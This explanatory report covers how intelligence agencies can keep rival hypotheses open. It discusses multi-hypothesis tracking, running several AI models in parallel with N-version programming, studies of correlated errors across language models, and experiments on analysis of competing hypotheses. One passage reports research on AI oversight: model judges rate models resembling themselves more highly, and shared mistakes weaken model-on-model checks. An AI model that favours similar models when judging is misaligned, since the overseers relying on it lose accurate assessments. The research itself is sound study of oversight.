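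Trackers often don't share the alternative hypotheses they keep. The review in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion reports that almost all practical systems with several linked trackers send on a single hypothesis, because sending several would take more bandwidth than sending the original measurements. The receiving tracker then has to treat the sender's best guess as settled, and it also faces the problem of correlated estimates. Coraluppi proposes that the receiver treat the sender's track labels as further evidence, which it can overrule. The receiver could then separate two columns that the sender had joined, provided it also received the underlying measurements.

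Operators usually see only the best hypothesis too. When a rival overtakes it, tracks on the screen can jump or swap labels, which the review calls "hypothesis hopping" and describes as very disconcerting. One remedy is to delay the display slightly and smooth the tracks, but this also hides the software's switch to a different account of what happened. Mitzel's *Use of Multiple Sensors in Wide-Area Correlation/Tracking of Ships* describes a tracker from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that instead gave out its most likely hypotheses with their probabilities. Exporting alternatives is therefore possible, at least for sparse data such as ship sightings, though commanders would still need a usable way to see them.

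### From tracks to intentions

Part of this procedure carries over easily to exercise, bluff and attack, which are also rival explanations of one set of data. Storing three intentions takes almost no computing power, so a system doesn't need to delete an attack hypothesis with a 5 percent probability to save computation. The number of combinations grows only when the system also keeps alternatives for individual reports, such as "drill" or "operation" for the intercepted word. Ten such two-way choices and three intentions make 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 combinations, about as many as the faster version of Reid's algorithm can handle. Keeping both translations until other evidence favors one seems a practical use of deferred commitment.

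Intelligence fusion would need different rules for merging hypotheses. A tracker combines hypotheses that put the vehicles in nearly the same places, but a bluff and an attack can look identical on the map until someone fires. Pruning hypotheses by probability alone would also be unsuitable, because an unlikely attack matters more to a commander than an unlikely duplicate track.

The scores are also less trustworthy. Engineers can measure P_D by driving vehicles past a sensor hundreds of times, but nobody can measure as directly how often an army that is about to attack brings bridge layers, and the adversary can choose to display or hide them. If the true ratio in the example were 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the probability of B would be 55 percent, not 77. Keeping both hypotheses would still help, but a precise figure would overstate how much the agency knows.

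Unlike the origin of the noon detection, intentions can also change. The commander may be on exercise on Monday and receive orders on Thursday to attack, so Monday's evidence for an exercise may be correct and still mislead on Friday. Trackers face a similar problem when an aircraft starts to turn, and they handle it by letting each object switch between motion models. A system for tracking intentions could include hypotheses such as "exercise until Thursday, then attack", one for each day on which the plan might change.

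If an attack is two days away and the next informative image is three days away, deferring the decision amounts to deciding not to respond. When somebody has to act before the data show which hypothesis is correct, McMillan and Lim suggest using the most probable one at that moment while the tracker continues to maintain the others. As with a single warning, the government can move a brigade while an exercise is still the most likely explanation. The software can keep all three hypotheses after the brigade moves, but it should record the move because the garrison's commander may respond to it.

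## Running different AI models in parallel

A tracker that keeps many hypotheses still generates them all with one program, so it misses whatever its designers left out. Another proposed safeguard is to give the same question to several AI models that differ in developer, training data, architecture, prompt or method, and treat disagreement as a warning. If three models read the record on the garrison and answer "exercise" while a fourth answers "bluff", an analyst finds out why before the commander sees an assessment. This safeguard helps only if the models make different mistakes, and software engineers have been testing a similar assumption since the 1980s.

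### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Some systems ran just two versions and treated a difference between them as an alarm, much as the proposal for AI models does. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself after a set delay if their outputs differed too much. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

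In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested how often separately written versions of a program fail together. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 126, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

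All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so using two universities did not prevent them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The student with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

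Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper acknowledged that it covered only one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and it did not conclude that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that extra versions improve reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

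### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains how teams that never speak to each other can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and most teams get the hard ones wrong more often. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs from the same population,

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

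The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each AI model is wrong 1 percent of the time on the easier 90 percent of an agency's questions and 41 percent of the time on the harder 10 percent, for an overall error rate of 5 percent. If all the questions were equally hard, two models would both be wrong on 0.25 percent of them. With this mix of easy and hard questions, both are wrong on about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times as many, even though neither copies the other.

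Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A covariance replaces the variance and measures how far the two methods find the same inputs hard. Suppose a second method also has a 5 percent error rate but finds a different tenth of the questions hard. Both methods are then wrong on only 0.09 percent of questions, compared with 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that doing better than independence is possible in theory, and Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for hardware.

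In these models, a question's difficulty means only how often such programs fail on it. A question that any sergeant could answer may be "hard" for every language model if they all learned the same mistake. This matters when an agency buys several models for variety. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* contrasts teams that choose how they work with teams that a higher authority requires to work differently. An agency that licenses models from two companies lets both choose how they work, so it gets whatever differences happen to result.

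At the garrison, forcing the channels to differ might mean that one estimates the chance of an attack from past springs, while another considers only whether the army has the fuel, blood and ammunition that an attack would need. These methods will mostly fail on different occasions. The first will fail when this spring is unlike the others, and the second when the army exercises with full supplies or the commander stages them for a bluff.

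### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

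That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. But among agent programs in a single language, the figure ranged from 17 to 155 times, so the agents' lower figure does not show that they are more independent than the students.

Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many computed the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle sometimes covers them. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs from the same agent system and 55 percent of pairs from different systems.

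Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56 percent to about 68 percent. However, more than half of all the single-program failures came from one bad program, which any two others could outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. If 18 programs shared those 419 failures and voting removed nearly all the others, the average would be almost exactly 131. Voting therefore seems to have removed most individual mistakes but done very little about the one that many programs shared.

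Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, so their results depend less on one piece of geometry. They varied the model (12 of them), the programming language (five) and the style of prompt (three), and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured what share of voting's possible gain each kind of variation achieved. For example, if single programs solve 88 percent of problems, a vote would solve 93 percent if failures were independent, and the actual vote solves 90 percent, then the vote has achieved 40 percent of the possible gain.

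Across all combinations, groups of three delivered 43 percent and groups of five 44 percent. The share of problems solved rose from 88 percent for single programs to 90 percent for groups of three and 91 percent for groups of five. The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97 percent, just below the 98 percent for GPT-OSS alone. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is discouraging for intelligence agencies, which most want a second model to catch the unusual cases.

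Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same basic error of using totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Similarly, two models assessing the garrison could give different answers, "exercise" and "attack", while both wrongly treating all forty tanks as real. The disagreement would alert an analyst to a problem, but just choosing between the two answers would leave the false premise in place.

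Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found larger gains on three small programming tasks. They compared pairs of AI-written programs with pairs that people had written before language models existed, and with mixed pairs. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, which is a more forgiving rule than a majority vote. The AI-written programs also tended to fail together, though on two of the tasks generally less than the human ones did. The mixed pairs usually did best, and on one task some failed less often than they would have if the two programs' failures were independent, an effect that Littlewood and Miller had thought possible.

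### The same wrong answers from hundreds of models

Analysts' questions are more like questions with several plausible answers than like programming tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a public Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

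Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by nearly 8 points on HuggingFace; Helm lacked consistent data on architecture. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models, by about 13 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. An agency that buys the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore lose more independence through their accuracy than it gains by using separate companies.

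Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. They compared only models from different developers and used a measure that also includes the probability each model gives to each option. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Mamba, an architecture quite unlike that of most language models, may not be different enough to reduce these shared mistakes.

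Errors in the answer key could account for part of the trend, because they make up more of the apparent shared mistakes as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues also found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models had more distinctive failures because weak models tended to share crude ones, such as running out of time. On multiple-choice questions, weak models may instead guess, which would scatter their errors. An agency can't safely use either result to predict how its own models will behave on its own questions.

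Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, checked whether models from different providers share errors they are confident about. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. GPT-4.1 also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Chance would have produced roughly 3 to 5 matches for each pair, given how often each model favored particular wrong letters. Both providers' models tended to repeat these answers when Ding asked again. The sample is very small, the Opus result could be chance, and some questions may have wrong answer keys. Ding calls the check exploratory, but its results agree with those of the much larger studies.

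Similarity also affects how models review other models' work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 percent against 41). A model that settles disagreements between two others may therefore favor whichever shares its mistakes.

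Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by twenty firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. But a correct hypothesis is lost in the same way when every model ranks it low, and adding models of the same kind does little to prevent this.

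### How different models come to share errors

Models can come to share errors through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), including its wrong answers. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and the student repeats four-fifths of those errors and adds enough of its own to be wrong on 12 percent. Both are then wrong on 8 percent of questions, whereas independent models with the same error rates would both be wrong on 1.2 percent. The student may have a different name, owner and architecture, and its answers may not reveal the connection.

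Kim and colleagues found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, which shows how hard such relationships are to see. The cause could be something other than distillation, but an agency that had chosen the two models as separate channels would have had almost no protection against shared errors.

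Models can also become similar without copying each other, because developers collect text from many of the same websites. A false statement that appears on enough pages can reach every model. Almeida and colleagues suggest that public code on sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow leads models to write code in similar ways. Even companies that write their own training software and design their own architecture may train on much of the same text.

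An agency can itself make two models more alike by training both on its past assessments. Before paying for a second model, it should ask both suppliers what data they used and whether they trained on another model's outputs. It should then test the pair, since suppliers may not know the answers or may withhold them.

### Which differences help most

The evidence on each way of making channels differ is uneven.

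| What changes | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same model | Nogueira and colleagues | Three programs from one model delivered 27% of the possible gain from voting |
| New prompt | Nogueira and colleagues | 44% with mixed prompts, 41% with one prompt |
| New programming language | Nogueira and colleagues | 44% with mixed languages, 37% with one language |
| New model | Nogueira and colleagues | 44% with mixed models, 27% with one model |
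| New training data | No test that changed only the data | Unknown, though common data is a likely cause of shared errors |
| New method | Almeida and colleagues, pairing human and AI programs | Usually the best pairs, on three small tasks |

The groups with one prompt or one language could still contain several models, so the gap within each row is more informative than the percentages. The gap is 17 percentage points for a new model, 7 for a new language and 3 for a new prompt.

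Asking the same model again is the cheapest option, but it is a poor check on the first answer. In Ding's main study, GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. At least 40 of the 50 answers agreed on 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. Almeida and colleagues got more variety by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. But on one task, raising it from the lowest setting to the highest cut the number of usable programs from 3,723 to 1,964.

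Prompts that only ask for originality do little. One prompt style that Nogueira and colleagues tried asked for unconventional solutions, and it barely changed which tests the programs failed. Changing the order of the answer options can reveal more. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer on only 56 percent of 48 questions. An agency could easily list "bluff" first in one run and "exercise" first in another, and distrust any answer that changes with the order. This would not catch an answer that the model gives for the same bad reason every time.

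Evidence on the effect of using different programming languages is mixed. Language differences had a moderate effect in the larger study, but on one of Almeida and colleagues' tasks, pairing C++ programs with Java programs improved reliability about nine times as much as pairing programs from the whole AI-written pool. The closest equivalent in intelligence might be to have one model read a Russian document in the original and another read an English translation, though neither study tested that.

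The largest gap in the evidence is about training data. Goel and colleagues point out that to show what causes the effects of similarity, researchers would need to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Existing comparisons between developers change the data, architecture and instruction training together, so they can't isolate the effect of the data. The case for a new method is stronger in theory, but human programmers differ from language models in almost everything, so we can't tell from Almeida and colleagues' result which difference mattered.

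### When a second model is worth having

Even when models tend to make the same errors, disagreement between them can help flag wrong answers. Suppose an agency puts 1,000 yes-or-no questions to its main model, which gets 100 wrong. A second model also gets 100 wrong, and 40 of the errors are the same, an overlap not far from what recent tests have found. The two models disagree on 120 questions, including 60 of the 100 that the main model got wrong. On the 880 questions where they agree, 4.5 percent of the answers are wrong, compared with 10 percent for the main model alone. If the models' errors were independent, that figure would be 1.2 percent. Running the second model takes only a few seconds of computing, so the comparison is worthwhile as long as nobody treats agreement as proof.

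Knight and Leveson report that some engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever both versions gave it. An agency that rarely learns whether its assessments were right might be tempted to test its AI models the same way. It would then count every shared error as a success, which would inflate the measured accuracy of both models.

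The alarm also takes up analysts' time when the main model is right, as it is in the other 60 disagreements in the example. A weaker second model that gets 300 questions wrong, independently of the main model, would expose 70 of the main model's errors, ten more than before, but raise 270 false alarms. If an analyst needs an hour for each disagreement, finding one error would take nearly five hours instead of two. Repeated false alarms would also make analysts more skeptical of a real one.

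Weak members can also make a group look better than it is. In one comparison by Almeida and colleagues, pairing human programs with programs from weaker AI models appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million. They warn that this figure is deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. Weak members can also make a vote less reliable. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, programs from one pair of weak models did worse voting in groups of five than they did singly. An agency should therefore compare any group with its best single model, and count the errors that each added model exposes and the false alarms it raises.

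The response to an alarm matters as much as the choice of models. The system should record every model's answer before the models debate, and keep the lone "bluff" and its reasons even if the other models outvote it. The Swedish railway could turn its signals red because a stopped train is usually safe. A government has no such default, so someone has to go back to the original evidence to avoid provoking a war by treating an exercise as an attack, or losing one by making the opposite mistake.

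## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its tests on people

When parallel models disagree about the garrison, somebody still has to weigh the hypotheses of exercise, bluff and attack against the evidence. The best-known procedure for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Stech and Elsässer extended to cover deception. Official handbooks for analysts in the United States and Britain teach it, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. It has performed much worse in experiments than that endorsement suggests, although some of its steps do seem useful for keeping rival hypotheses under consideration.

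### The eight steps

Heuer developed the method for CIA analysts and set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Heuer, 1999). He thought analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely, find evidence that fits it and stop there, without noticing that most of that evidence also fits the alternatives.

In the first step, a group of analysts with different backgrounds lists the possible hypotheses. They can drop a hypothesis that evidence contradicts, but should keep one that lacks support so far. Heuer's main example is deception, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence. In the second step, they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but haven't.

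The third step is to build a matrix, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Analysts work across one row at a time, marking the item as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis. For the garrison, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty vehicles left before dawn | C | C | C |
| A supply clerk complained about field-hospital generators | I | I | C |
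| An informant saw soldiers loading ammunition | I | C | C |
| There is no sign of a reserve call-up | C | C | I |
| **Inconsistencies** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Fourth, the analysts reword the hypotheses where necessary and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart, such as the vehicles' departure. They keep the removed items on a separate list. Fifth, they work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, so here bluff and attack tie.

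Sixth, the analysts ask how much the result depends on a few items of evidence. Without the informant, all three hypotheses would have one inconsistency each, so the analysts should check his reliability first. Seventh, they report how likely each hypothesis is, including those they ranked low. Eighth, they name future events that would change their judgment, such as a reserve call-up.

The procedure depends on finding diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares evidence that lacks this quality to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio. If the clerk's complaint has a 40 percent chance of turning up before an attack and a 5 percent chance during an exercise, the ratio is 8 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 to 1 doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses.

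Heuer argues that ACH would have helped in 1998, when US intelligence saw no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon. Analysts would have had to consider the hypothesis that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and ask whether they could expect to see evidence of a hidden test. That seems right, but Heuer chose the case knowing how it ended, and analysts who had listed concealment might still have ranked it last.

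### Counting inconsistencies and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines how probable each hypothesis was beforehand (its prior probability) with how well it predicts the evidence. Counting inconsistencies leaves out the prior and simplifies the second part. Suppose H1 has a prior probability of 0.8 and H2 has 0.2, and a new piece of evidence has a probability of 0.3 under H1 and 0.6 under H2. An analyst would probably mark the evidence as inconsistent with H1 and consistent with H2.

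| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the evidence | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Inconsistencies | 1 | 0 |
| Prior × probability of the evidence | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Probability after the evidence | 67% | 33% |

The count favors H2, while Bayes' rule still favors H1 by 2 to 1. A second independent item of the same strength would make the hypotheses equally likely, and a third would favor H2 by 2 to 1. The two methods therefore disagree most when there is little evidence and one hypothesis starts out much more likely, as at a garrison whose vehicles have left for an exercise every spring for the past eight years. An analyst could add those exercises to the matrix as a row. But they are consistent with an exercise, a bluff or an attack this year, so the analyst could easily remove the row at the fourth step.

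The fourth step can also discard weak evidence that adds up. Five independent items, each with a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under another, would together favor the first hypothesis by 7.6 to 1. But each item looks consistent with both hypotheses, so it seems to have no diagnostic value.

Ignoring supporting evidence favors vague hypotheses, which seldom conflict with anything. On the five-point scale that many versions of ACH use, a hypothesis that strongly fits four items and strongly conflicts with a fifth scores −2. A hypothesis that is neutral on nearly everything and mildly conflicts with one item scores −1 and wins. A deception hypothesis that can be stretched to accommodate almost any evidence could win this way.

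Heuer anticipated some of these problems. He calls the count a rough ranking, suggests analysts may enter probabilities in the cells, and writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst who entered probabilities, multiplied them down each column and included the priors would be applying Bayes' rule, assuming the items of evidence were independent. But the usual instructions for ACH don't include priors, and ACH software counts inconsistencies.

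### Confirmation bias and the explosion on the USS Iowa

Early evidence for ACH was thin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that a study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found significant advantages over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the same results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts with one problem but not the other.

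Cheikes and colleagues at the research organization MITRE ran a more demanding test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. They later republished the study with Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, considered three explanations for a fatal explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed. Half the participants used ACH and rated each item as they read it, while the others rated all the items at the end.

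The researchers measured bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly that person rated later evidence as supporting it. Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. For the whole sample, it was 0.36 without ACH and 0.28 with it, which could also be chance.

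The large effect on the inexperienced group comes from five people without ACH and seven with it. The significance test counted nine observations from each person, 108 in all, so it probably overstated how certain the effect was. ACH also did little to move people off their first impressions. The researchers arranged the evidence to make friction in the gun the best explanation by the end, but both groups still gave another explanation the most points. That arrangement relied on the researchers' own ratings of the evidence, which some participants disagreed with.

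### Fifty British analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues tested working analysts on a problem with a calculable answer. Fifty trainees at a British intelligence organization, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. A random half of the analysts first took a half-day course in ACH and were told to use it. Bayes' rule, with the attributes treated as independent, gave probabilities of 46, 31, 15 and 8 percent for the four tribes.

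| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% (of the 16 who could be checked) |

With four tribes to choose from, guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, so neither group did well. The drop in the use of population shares is to be expected, because ACH has no place for priors. ACH did make analysts more thorough and led far more of them to test their assumptions.

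Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence, while 19 added up evidence on both sides. The experiment therefore measured the effect of teaching ACH more than the effect of following it exactly. That is probably the more useful measurement for an agency deciding whether to run the course. The analysts who broke the rule may also have had good reason to, since following it means discarding information.

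The analysts also gave a numerical probability for each tribe, and members of the research team analyzed these probabilities separately. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. The average error per tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference in error between the groups could be due to chance, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse, which makes a large benefit on this task unlikely.

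The same data contain the best result for ACH in any of these experiments. Analysts rated how useful each attribute was, and the correlation between their ratings and a mathematical measure of usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. Working along the rows apparently helped ACH users recognize diagnostic evidence. But better ratings went with more accurate probabilities only in the group without ACH. This may be because the scoring rule discarded what ACH users had learned from the rows.

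### Correcting and averaging the probabilities

Simple arithmetic improved the answers much more than ACH did. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent, changing them as little as possible. Answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, would become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This cut the 50 analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers brought it down to 9, a total fall of 61 percent. Groups as small as three got most of the gain from averaging.

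Part of that improvement needed no knowledge of the tribes. An answer of 25 percent for every tribe would have had an error of 13.5 points, about two-thirds of the way from 23 to 9. Averaging pulls answers toward the middle, which was not far from the truth on this problem but would be further from it on a question where one hypothesis is nearly certain. But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers did contain some information.

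An agency could apply both corrections to people or to models with little effort, but averaging hides dissent. If 49 analysts put the chance of an attack at 5 percent and one puts it at 90, the average is 6.7 percent, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that one analyst thought an attack was very likely. The agency should store the individual probabilities and reasons with the average.

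### Uncertain informants, law students and the layout of the matrix

The tribe problem used exact and reliable figures, which intelligence analysts rarely have. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, with a result such as "likely", and two informants, graded with NATO's letters for reliability and numbers for credibility. The ACH group used the scoring method of a widely used software tool from the Palo Alto Research Center.

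ACH made no significant difference to whether people's probabilities added up, whether their final choices matched those probabilities, or how closely the probabilities followed Bayes' rule. People using ACH were slightly less consistent between pairs of cases that differed only in having the two hypotheses swapped. Their answers differed by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for people not using ACH, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

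The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. When they considered an informant no more reliable than a coin toss, they still moved their scores about 30 percent as far as they would have for a perfectly reliable claim. Three such informants could nearly cancel out one excellent source. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so ACH may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, this tendency would be a serious problem for a fusion system that receives hundreds of poor reports a day.

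Karvetski and Mandel also summarize an experiment by Whitesmith, which tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to analysts. The scenario drew on prewar intelligence about Iraqi weapons, so it was closer to real work than the scenarios about tribes or graffiti. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on how much the order of the evidence influenced people. The possibility that a source was lying had the largest effect on people's judgments of credibility.

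In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2020), 191 law students read about a suspect and chose 6 of 24 questions to ask. Half the questions could produce evidence of guilt and the other half evidence of innocence. One group had learned about ACH and the other about biases in general. Both groups preferred the questions that might clear the suspect, so there was no confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. The students also seem not to have applied ACH properly, which makes this a weak test of the method.

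Dhami and another team later tested the layout of the matrix. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence as a standard ACH matrix, as a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, or as text. People who saw the hypotheses down the side were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence. The standard layout had no such benefit. The finding needs to be replicated, but a software designer could offer the other layout with almost no extra work.

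The same team gave four problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, and 15 percent relied on conflicting evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on conflicting evidence alone changed theirs, though that group had just nine people. If most analysts already weigh both sides, a method designed to reduce confirmation bias is less useful to them.

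### How well the defenses of ACH hold up

Heuer's claim that ACH leaves an audit trail is partly right. A reviewer can see which hypotheses the analysts considered and find the cell where two people disagree. An attack hypothesis that ranks last also stays on file with its evidence, which protects it from the pruning failure even if the ranking is poor. But the trail can mislead. In the tribe experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently. British Defence Intelligence's handbook also uses the name ACH, but its scoring rule differs from Heuer's. Analysts score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, so a reviewer also needs to know which version they used.

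Supporters also say that ACH was meant for teams. Heuer recommends a group for listing hypotheses, and most of the experiments tested people working alone. The only team experiment that Dhami and colleagues discuss had nine groups of three students, all using a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. There were no teams working without ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the method helped, but it suggests that choosing people with different views matters. A team could get more from the matrix if each member filled in a copy before seeing anyone else's, because a single shared matrix tends to hide disagreement.

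The complaint about short, artificial tasks is the most serious of the three. Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are murkier, and that a method which fails on easy problems is unlikely to help with hard ones. This is not entirely convincing. Heuer designed the matrix partly because people can't keep track of several hypotheses and many items of evidence at once, and that limit matters less with three pieces of evidence than with three hundred. The MITRE test, with 60 items, came closest to the conditions Heuer had in mind, and ACH gave experienced analysts no measurable benefit in it. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a review of earlier experiments, also found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence problems. Still, nobody in these experiments used ACH for weeks on a live question.

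Nearly all of the tests also skipped the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses, because the researchers supplied them. Dhami and colleagues mention one small exception, a study of 27 junior engineers in which those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using two other techniques. ACH might help a group of experts think of a bluff that none of them would have considered alone, but there is almost no evidence either way.

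### Automating the matrix

The Palo Alto software already calculates the scores. A "very inconsistent" mark counts 4 points against a hypothesis if the evidence is highly reliable and relevant, and 1 point if it is neither. Consistent evidence does not affect the score. A language model could also fill in the cells in seconds, but if the program kept this scoring rule, it would still ignore priors and supporting evidence. The ranking would still be wrong, and the matrix would be large enough to make the analysis look thorough.

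Speed makes double counting worse. If the railway worker's story arrives by three routes and the software gives each report its own row, the count against an exercise rises from 2 to 4. People also double count without software. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' rule. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH users tended to score two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and that making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. ACH has no step for comparing one row with another. Software could add one by grouping rows that share a provenance tag and scoring each group once, or by giving less weight to later rows that add new information.

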